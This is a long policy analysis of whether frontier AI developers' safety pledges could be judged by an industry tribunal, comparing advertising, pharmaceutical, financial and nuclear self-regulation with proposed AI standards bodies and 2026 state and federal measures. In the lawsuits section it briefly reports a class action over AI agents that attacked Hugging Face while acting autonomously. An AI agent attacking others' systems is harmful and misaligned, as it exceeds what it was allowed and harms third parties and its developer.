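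But developers have signed several shared texts, beginning with the White House and Seoul commitments. In September 2026 four of the Forum's six members, along with Nvidia and xAI, signed a new set of commitments at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, a company team that tests them, an independent outside assessor and a board committee. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that several developers also accepted ten principles for responsible development in December.

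The wording of these texts is a bigger obstacle than their number. Two members of Wang's team independently scored every company on every indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, even with a detailed rubric. They blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments. A panel would have the same difficulty judging a promise to "protect children", but much less difficulty judging a promise to hire an outside assessor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers to hire outside safety auditors. A panel could check whether each developer had met that deadline without settling any scientific question.

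### Lawsuits and competition law

Developers have good reason to worry that a plaintiff would use a panel's finding in court. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs cite California's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

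A ruling that OpenAI had broken its safety framework would help plaintiffs like these, who might also demand the evidence OpenAI had given the panel. A tribunal can state that complying with its decision is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the National Advertising Division does, but the company can still be sued, as Apple was over Apple Intelligence.

Advertisers still use their tribunal despite the legal risk, so that risk alone cannot explain why the AI industry has none. Duball's examples also date from 2026, three years after the founders chose the Forum's purposes. The risk of lawsuits therefore better explains why members would resist a tribunal now than why they left one out in 2023.

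Competition law is an even weaker explanation, because publishing a finding on whether a member kept a past promise carries little legal risk. The members also signed an agreement to share sensitive information, even though such sharing between competitors carries some legal risk.

### Members as owners of the Forum

A tribunal would need approval from the Forum's board, where every seat belongs to a company the tribunal could judge. With six members, each company would expect to face a complaint eventually, and would know that its rivals could read any ruling against it.

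Drug companies fund the PMCPA and it still rules against them, so industry money is not the decisive problem. But most members of the PMCPA's Appeal Board are independent, while the Forum's board has no independent seats. The Forum could add a panel of outsiders without changing its funding, but its six member companies would have to agree.

The Forum is unlikely to change by itself because its members control it. But advertisers, publishers and drug companies also preferred not to be judged, and they still set up tribunals, usually under pressure from outside their industries.

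### What made other industries accept a judge

| Industry | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American securities dealers | In 1938 Congress let dealers police one another, with the SEC holding direct control in reserve | The NASD, in 1939 |
| American advertising | Criticism from the consumer movement and calls for regulation | The National Advertising Division, in 1971 |
| British advertising | In 1974 the government threatened to legislate | A levy to pay for a stronger Advertising Standards Authority |
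| American nuclear power | The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 | An industry body that inspects plants and grades them in private |
| American chemicals | The Bhopal disaster in 1984 | Responsible Care, a code that at first had no explicit penalties |
| British newspapers | In 1990 an official committee gave publishers 18 months to avoid a statutory tribunal | The Press Complaints Commission, in 1991 |
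| British newspapers | The Leveson report of 2012 and the Royal Charter of 2013 | IPSO, in 2014, outside the Charter system |

The clearest case is the Press Complaints Commission. Publishers knew what they had to set up, how long they had and what would happen if they failed.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the table leaves out industries that were threatened and didn't build a tribunal. Pressure also doesn't always produce a tribunal, or a good one. The chemical industry responded to a disaster with a code but no body to judge compliance, and British publishers twice set up a weaker body than the official inquiry had recommended.

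Still, the pattern fits AI well, because governments have asked developers to make promises but not to let anyone judge whether they keep them. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody gave the companies a deadline for setting up a body to check that they did.

The White House came closer to the older pattern in 2026. It considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李's summary of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action, and the three companies went ahead with plans for their own standards body.

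That request carried no penalty for failing to meet it. Duball reports that President Trump called the new commitments "morally binding" when the companies signed them on 29 September, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The government announced no way to enforce the commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

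The absence of a credible threat is the most convincing explanation, because the others also applied in industries that now have tribunals. It would be even stronger if a government had made such an offer to AI developers and they had responded. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical even of new bodies, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create them mainly to answer public concern.

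Congress may now be threatening AI developers with regulation. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them would rely on independent organisations to verify safety. None of the three, as described, would spare developers regulation in return for setting up their own tribunal.

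### Do state laws make an industry judge more or less likely?

California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) reports that California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which leaves less room for dispute over which companies count as frontier developers.

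These laws make a tribunal less attractive to developers, because an industry ruling on conduct that a state can already punish would add a second process and could give the attorney general evidence.

Even with the state laws, a tribunal would still be useful to almost everyone else. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's law, and the Midas Project still has no published decision on its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. A tribunal could also hear complaints about promises that the state laws may not cover, such as OpenAI's promise to give outside assessors employee-level access.

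Developers might start to want a common judge if states interpreted the same framework differently. Suppose New York decided that high cyber risk alone triggered OpenAI's special safeguards, while California accepted that the model also had to show long-range autonomy. OpenAI would then benefit from one expert interpretation that both states followed, though neither would have to.

An Illinois law could make a tribunal's work easier. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits should produce better evidence than campaign groups can gather from public documents. They will probably also lead to new disputes, because an auditor and a developer can disagree about what a framework requires.

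The state laws probably make developers less likely to create a tribunal voluntarily, even though the laws leave a need for one. A legislature could change that by rewarding developers that take part. Thomas describes a California bill, SB 813, under which developers could earn some protection from liability by letting a licensed private organisation verify their safety. A state could offer similar protection to developers that accept an independent panel's rulings.

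## Would the AI standards bodies proposed in 2026 judge pledges?

None of the AI standards bodies proposed in 2026 clearly has the job of ruling on whether a developer kept a safety pledge. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would come closest, because it would set out what developers' earlier promises require in practice. A more detailed plan by Mark Thomas includes a procedure for deciding disputes about compulsory rules, but not about pledges.

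### From federal supervision to self-regulation

In April 2026 Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who studies AI governance, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, modelled on FINRA and supervised by the federal government. Google adopted the same structure in a June policy paper and called it a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body that industry would fund and the government would supervise. He wanted it running before the end of the year.

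Rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Developers had a practical reason to want a regular procedure. That summer the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and forced the company to disable it, and the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

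Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Stan writes that the White House's draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

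Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued working on a standards body without the government. Their talks had grown out of Hassabis's essay and began before September's public alarm about AI safety (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

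By then they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). In early December there was still no public sign that the Authority had opened.

### What each body would do

Thomas pointed out in July that the other proposals did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. The table compares his plan with those proposals and with a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball to have private bodies certify developers. A dash marks a function not mentioned in Thomas's article or in press accounts of the plan.

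| Function | Google and Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan | Thomas | Standards Authority | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Yes | Implied by the FINRA model | Yes, if the supervisor approves | Yes | Yes, each certifier sets its own |
| Testing before release | Yes, but who checks is unspecified | — | Yes, including models for internal use | Support for outside testers; its own tests undecided | Up to each certifier |
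| Incident reporting | — | — | — | Yes | Up to each certifier |
| Accrediting auditors | — | — | Possible licences for developers' safety officers | Yes | Government licenses the certifiers |
| Interpreting earlier pledges | — | — | — | Yes | Not part of the plan |
| Deciding contested breaches | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes | Unspecified | Certifier decides whether a developer still qualifies |
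| Sanctions | Unspecified | Unspecified | Extra tests and monitoring; heavier penalties from the supervisor | Unspecified | Loss of certificate and legal protection |
| Government supervisor | Yes | SEC | Agency in the Commerce Department | None | Licensing commission |

### Interpreting a pledge and judging it

The Authority would turn developers' voluntary commitments into concrete standards of practice. 李 describes this part of its work as clarifying how developers should carry out promises they have already made.

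In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the Authority could have written a standard under which a public preview counts as deployment and the model card is due the same day. That would settle the next such dispute, but not whether Google broke the Seoul commitments in March 2025, because a tribunal would still have to decide what the original wording required at the time.

Clear standards would nevertheless make later judging much easier than it was for Wang and colleagues, who had to work from vague commitments.

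The danger is that the companies would define what their own promises mean. If the three founders agreed that a preview was not deployment, they could all release models as previews without publishing a card, and cite a standard in their defence. The Authority could reduce this risk by publishing drafts for comment and giving outsiders a majority on the committee that approves them, but its membership rules are still undecided.

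Its choice of staff raises a similar problem. In September, the candidates under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 李. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Authority would accredit assessors, so Barnes would need to leave METR or stay out of some decisions. Christiano would need to leave the foundation's board or stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Few people know the subject better, and similar conflicts will keep arising because the field is small.

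Even a well-staffed Authority might have little power to penalize a developer. The only penalty that follows naturally from its planned functions is withdrawing an auditor's accreditation, which would punish the auditor, not the developer.

### The White House deadlines

The White House has become more involved in developers' pledges but has not created a body to judge them. Six companies signed an accord there in September, which Duball identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

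A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In December it agreed on a schedule with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

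Anyone could check most of these promises against a calendar, so they are much easier to judge than a promise to keep risk low. But the accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance.

The task force includes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, so a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would run a legal risk. A company that missed the deadline and admitted doing so would probably face only embarrassment.

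### How Thomas's body would decide a dispute

Thomas's procedure begins with inspection, so it would not depend on a complaint:

1. Enforcement staff, separate from the technical staff who design the tests, would audit how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own employees were going to use it.
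2. If the staff found a possible violation and the developer contested it, the two sides would enter a settlement process. Its main purpose would be to fix the problem, not to punish the developer.
3. Formal adjudication would follow only in the rare cases that settlement could not resolve.
4. The losing developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court.

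The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would focus on major violations, for which it could suspend a released model or impose a substantial fine.

Suppose Norwell AI, the fictional developer from the advertising example, gives its engineers a new model without running the required biological tests, then tells the examiners that the model is just an update of one that passed. In a settlement, Norwell might run the tests, accept a written definition of "update" and submit to closer monitoring. If it refused to settle, adjudicators would decide whether the rule covered this model.

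Thomas expects the SRO to enforce its rules because developers want someone to scrutinise their rivals, and enforcing any given rule will always benefit some developer. The statute would also oblige the SRO to act, and the supervisor could punish the SRO for failing to do so or bring its own case against the developer. The legal duty and the supervisor's powers are probably more reliable than rivalry, because competitors have little reason to report each other for a practice they share, as the drug industry's tribunal shows.

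This would be a real tribunal, but it might not judge pledges. If the SRO's rules required a test once a year and Norwell had promised one every month, Norwell could skip eleven tests a year without breaking the SRO's rules. The SRO could enforce such promises by requiring members to follow the safety frameworks they publish, as California's law already does, but some developers might then publish less demanding frameworks.

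Thomas also leaves out details that have mattered elsewhere. He does not say whether the SRO would publish its settlements, as FINRA does. He also does not give outsiders a right to have a complaint heard, so the Midas Project might only be able to send the SRO a tip.

The board would approve the rules and hear appeals, and some of its members would come from the losing developer's competitors. In Thomas's design, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, which should prevent rivals from deciding a case by themselves. Requiring industry governors to stand aside from cases against their competitors would be a stronger safeguard.

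### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary system in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose a body, submit to regular audits and receive a certificate. In return, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

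A certifier could withdraw the certificate of a developer that stopped meeting its standards, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Ball's system therefore includes a judgment and a sanction, though the certifier would judge developers against its own standards and not directly against their promises. A certifier could make keeping those promises one of its standards.

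Thomas would compel every frontier developer to join one body, whereas Ball would give developers a reason to join one of several. Ball's approach might be easier to get through a legislature, and competition could encourage certifiers to develop better tests. But competition could also make certifiers lenient, since a developer could choose the one most likely to pass it, much as most large British publishers chose IPSO over IMPRESS. Ball relies on the threat of revoking certifiers' licences to prevent this, so his system would work only if the government watched them closely.

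The reward, protection from lawsuits, would matter a good deal to a developer facing many of them, but one that thought lawsuits unlikely would lose little by leaving. The protection would also deny people injured by a misused model the chance to recover damages from the company most able to pay.

### Would the largest developers control it?

An industry body may write rules that suit its richest members. A test that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a new company. This objection is especially strong for the Authority because three large developers are planning it.

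Thomas tries to limit developers' influence over his proposed SRO. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, instead of each appointing one. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. The government supervisor, not the SRO, would decide which companies had to join, starting with those that maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

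A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make the SRO less dependent on any single developer. But the largest providers also develop models, so they could still lobby over the size of the levy.

These safeguards are stronger than anything the Authority's planners have announced, but they may not last. Thomas cites FINRA's public majority as a precedent, and FINRA has since asked to end it. If Congress wanted to prevent a similar request, it would need to write the independent majority into the AI statute.

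### Developers outside the room

Some people in the industry also fear that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. According to 李, the Authority's planners do not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation.

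Thomas openly accepts some of this exclusion. Under the plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would have no role in the SRO and would follow rules made by the government supervisor. The supervisor could keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense. To use one in the United States, a company would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards or made it more dangerous.

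Leaving these rules to the government keeps closed-model developers from writing them for their competitors. It also spares small companies the cost of testing models that someone else built. But the supervisor would depend heavily on the SRO's expertise, so closed-model developers could still influence the rules indirectly. A register also can't stop individuals from downloading unapproved models, as Thomas concedes for foreign models in general.

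He would give foreign developers no votes or board seats, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that some tests require. Google's June paper suggests that, in the longer term, each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

### A supervisor under the president's control

The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Trump or a later president could pressure any agency supervising AI to protect a friendly company or punish a critical one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

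The worry became more concrete in November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was supposed to be independent, were then reporting informally to a White House office. Thomas would build his supervisor around this center because it already has experience testing models.

His answer is to make the SRO's board independent. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could change the SRO's rules only on set subjects and for stated reasons, and a court could review the changes.

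That would protect the SRO from sudden orders, but the supervisor could still veto new governors, refuse to approve the budget, and hear appeals from companies the SRO had ruled against. The easiest way for a president to protect one developer might be to have the supervisor overturn a ruling against it. The final appeal to a federal court might not help, because the developer would have won and would have no reason to appeal.

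### Lessons from financial crises

FINRA's admirers usually describe its ordinary work. But Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, looked for lessons about AI in financial crises in a September 2026 publication for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. The SEC's experience before the 2008 crisis is especially relevant to a voluntary body.

In 2004 the SEC created a programme that let the largest American investment banks opt in to SEC supervision of their whole groups. Five joined. By the end of September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and said "voluntary regulation does not work". One of his reasons was that banks could withdraw at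 will, which weakened the SEC's authority over them.

The Authority would have the same weakness, and no government agency would back it. The compulsory membership Thomas proposes would remove that weakness. But compulsory supervision also failed in 2008, when federally regulated banks such as Washington Mutual collapsed, so a statute does not guarantee that examiners will recognise a danger or act on it.

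Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Under the White House accord, AI developers also hire their own auditors. Accreditation by the Authority could exclude incompetent auditors, but it would not remove the incentive to please a client. A shared fund that assigned auditors to developers would address that incentive more directly.

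### The constitutional trade-off

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes on AI, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, have questioned whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. Their doubts matter because FINRA is still defending its own powers in court.

Thomas designed his SRO with that problem in mind. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, could enforce the rules itself and would hear appeals. The SRO might also need to delay its most severe sanctions until the supervisor had reviewed them, as FINRA must now do before expelling a firm. In that case, it would rely on the supervisor to suspend a dangerous model during the review.

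His answers to the constitutional and political objections conflict, because courts are more likely to accept the SRO if the government controls it closely, but close control gives the president more influence over its rulings. The Authority avoids the constitutional problem because it would have no government power, but that also means a developer could ignore it.

Some members of Congress would rely on government officials instead. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before any deployment, even internal. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A rival proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Under both bills, officials would judge whether a model was safe enough to deploy, not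 whether its developer had kept a promise. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

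## Does the tribunal model fit a few AI developers with rare, technical disputes?

A tribunal for frontier AI would probably decide fewer than ten cases a year, which is too few to run it the way advertisers or drug companies run theirs. A small industry can still police itself, as American nuclear operators have done with a few dozen companies, but they use confidential inspections backed by insurers and a government regulator.

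### How many cases would there be?

Most industry tribunals can draw cases from hundreds or thousands of firms. The 2025 figures for advertising and medicines come from BBB National Programs, the ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media* and the PMCPA. The number of disciplinary actions comes from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and the number of brokerage firms comes from InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

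| Body | Firms it can judge | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Any national advertiser that takes part | 143 closed in 2025 |
| Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) | Any advertiser in Britain | 383 formal investigations in 2025 |
| Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | Publishers that sign its contract | 555 complaints investigated in 2025 |
| Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) | Drug companies that join or opt in | 161 decided in 2025 |
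| World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), compliance cases | About 700 sports bodies | Very few reach a hearing |
| FINRA | 3,184 firms and their brokers | 730 new actions in 2024 |
| Groceries Code Adjudicator | 14 large retailers | Two investigations completed from 2013 to 2025 |
| AI tribunal (rough estimate) | 6 to 20 developers | 3 to 8 rulings a year |

These counts are not strictly comparable. FINRA includes minor violations and its work for stock exchanges in its count, while a law firm counted 552 actions for 2024 and 431 for 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

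The estimate for AI starts from disputes that reached the press. Between February and August 2025, journalists reported at least five disputes over missing, late or thin safety reports. TIME describes three of them, about Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's Deep Research and xAI's Grok 4. The Deep Research report came 22 days after the product's release, and Grok 4 still had no report in late August. Nolan adds disputes about Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At that rate, there would be eight or nine disputes a year.

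People might complain more often if a panel had a duty to hear them. Developers also release models quickly, and Shao (2026) reports that Google released four of its small Flash models in 106 days. Twenty complaints a year is therefore plausible. The PMCPA sent its panel 39% of the complaints it received in 2025, and at that rate twenty complaints would lead to about eight rulings.

The Groceries Code Adjudicator, a British public official who polices how large supermarkets treat their suppliers, oversees the set of firms most similar to the few AI developers. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* says the office has made "a real difference" to that treatment. This is the office's own opinion, but the office has kept operating with very few formal cases. It also has statutory powers and can fine retailers, and no voluntary AI body could count on either.

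### What changes when cases are rare

At eight rulings a year, an AI panel would need almost 18 years to decide as many cases as NAD closed in 2025. Developers would have few precedents to follow, all about models that nobody used any more. A badly reasoned ruling could also mislead the industry for years before a similar case let the panel correct it.

A full-time staff would be hard to justify. The PMCPA's panel has nine full-time posts, according to its progress report, which works out to roughly 18 decided cases per post. AI cases would take longer, but eight cases would not keep a team of engineers busy. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Five engineers would cost more than $600,000 per ruling, and their combined pay would exceed the Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue. A small secretariat with part-time judges would be much cheaper. An existing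 arbitration court could also take the cases, just as the Court of Arbitration for Sport hears WADA's rare compliance cases alongside hundreds of other sports disputes.

The PMCPA's funding method would not work either. Eight lost cases at its basic charge of £5,000 would bring in £40,000, less than one salary. An AI tribunal would need fixed fees paid in advance.

Fixed fees create a different problem with so few payers. If six developers shared the cost equally, one that left after losing a case would take a sixth of the budget with it. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024, roughly one in 800, and the lost fees would have barely affected its budget. An AI panel might hesitate to rule against a developer whose fees it needed. Five-year contracts, like those IPSO has with publishers, would reduce that pressure until renewal. Thomas's levy on computing power would reduce it further but would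 need a law.

### Judges and secret evidence

Not every member of a tribunal needs to be an expert in tests for dangerous capabilities with no ties to a developer, which matters because few such people exist. Jo Martin, who chairs the PMCPA's Appeal Board, is a barrister and part-time judge who describes the job as largely making sure that proceedings are fair. She also deals with conflicts of interest, and the board can bring in extra members to keep independent members in the majority.

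An AI tribunal could likewise have a lawyer as chair and a standing roster of perhaps thirty specialists from universities, government laboratories and related fields such as biosecurity. Each specialist would disclose shares, research grants and job offers, and either side could object to a specialist. Many disputes over pledges are about wording and dates, which judges from outside the industry can handle. The hope of a future job with a developer is a harder conflict of interest to remove. Banning specialists from working for any developer for two years after a ruling would deal with it, but would probably also shrink the roster.

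Secret evidence is a problem because a panel may need test results that would help an attacker or a competitor. Under the Seoul commitments (text in AGORA), companies may withhold such details from the public but should still share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments or an "appointed body". A government could appoint the tribunal as that body, so a closed hearing would be compatible with the pledge.

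Complainants cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to see. British courts partly solve this in national security cases by letting a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret material and argue for the excluded side. The advocate usually cannot discuss the material with that side afterwards, so a complainant in an AI dispute would lose some technical help when it mattered. The panel should then publish its finding, its reasons and a list of the kinds of evidence it left out. It should also decide on redactions itself, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI control much of what their outside assessors can publish.

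### Vague and changing pledges

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that the frameworks often left implicit what counts as a risk, why a company chose its thresholds, and how a test result translates into the severity or likelihood of harm. Without these explanations, a panel would find it hard to determine that a developer had crossed a threshold.

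A common code would help, but existing international standards are not ready to serve as one. Ziosi and colleagues note that these standards are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and change too slowly. It would be better to start with duties that a panel can check, such as publishing a safety report by a set date, naming outside testers and taking the action each test result requires.

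With so few cases, advance rulings might guide developers more than decisions on complaints would. In 2025, the PMCPA answered 161 questions about its code and decided the same number of cases. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have asked a panel whether high cyber risk alone triggered its special safeguards. The panel would hear only one side, so it should publish the question without the product's name, invite comments, and be bound by its answer only on the facts the developer disclosed.

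Developers also rewrite their pledges. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI launched two new models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same week that it removed persuasion from the risks it would assess before a release. OpenAI must have done much of its testing under the old version of the pledge and released the models under the new one, so a tribunal would need a rule for which version applies. The version in force when testing began seems fairer to the public, because otherwise a developer could repeal a promise the day before breaking it.

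To make that rule work, developers would file a dated copy of every version with the tribunal. They could still weaken their promises for future models, but they would have to do so publicly.

### Harm before a ruling

Tribunals are slow compared with model releases. The PMCPA took an average of 33.8 weeks to complete the 2025 complaints that it had finished by June 2026 (Fell, 2026, *2025 Annual Report*). Google could release about nine more models in that time at the pace of its Flash releases. The ASA is faster and met its targets of 60 or 115 days in 89% of formal investigations outside broadcasting.

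If a model were already giving dangerous assistance, an ordinary ruling would come too late, so an AI tribunal would need the power to make interim orders within days. It would base them on how strong the complaint looked and how serious and reversible the possible harm was. The mildest orders would require a developer to keep its test logs or publish a report it already had. A stronger order would bar the developer from giving more people access to the model until a hearing.

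A mistaken order could block an innocent developer's launch, so the panel should set an early end date for any order and hear the developer quickly. Voluntary bodies also face a risk under competition law whenever rivals have agreed to obey orders that hold back products. No order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for those models the panel would have to act before release.

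### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest example of a small, hazardous industry policing itself. American utilities created it in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, but they remained subject to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to an older NRC report, INPO had only 27 members, who were motivated by the fact that one company's actions affect all nuclear utilities.

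INPO inspects each plant with teams of its own experts and people from other power companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that these teams visited every American reactor about every two years and had drawn on some 13,000 people. Chief executives hear the criticism in person. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to numerical grades, tough language, confidentiality and insurance rates.

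The insurance incentive is unusually strong because one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all property cover for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The commentator Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability cover. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others.

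American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. But over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and electricity markets began to reward reliable plants. Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because there is no similar industry without an INPO to compare.

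Some cases suggest that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion that by 2002 had eaten most of the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

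The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants and grades them confidentially. It isn't a tribunal, because it doesn't hear public complaints or decide whether someone broke a promise. Confidentiality makes operators more willing to admit mistakes, but a similar body for AI wouldn't help the public tell whether a developer had kept its word. Such a body might well do more for safety than a tribunal would, because inspectors can find a fault before anyone has a reason to complain.

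AI also lacks most of the conditions that made INPO work. Utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they could show one another their weaknesses without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly, have no shared insurer and don't pay for one another's accidents. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Claims Journal (2010) reported that a White House commission might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil industry set up its safety centre inside its main trade association, which also lobbies, so the centre lacks some of the independence that Ellis considers essential.

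### What happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test because most of the dates are public. They come from TIME, Kahn and Nolan, and PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the lawmakers' letter.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental" and opens it to all free users within days |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says a model card will come with the full launch |
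| 16 April | Google relabels the model a "preview" and publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google adds details of specific tests and mentions unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Sixty lawmakers accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google names some testers |

Google called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It said it had tested the model before release and would publish one fuller report for each family of models.

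PauseAI relies on two paragraphs of the Seoul text. One of them, Paragraph I, requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It does not mention publication, and PauseAI claims only that Google broke its "spirit". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suspected that Google had not finished its tests before the release. That charge would be much more serious, but only Google's records could prove it.

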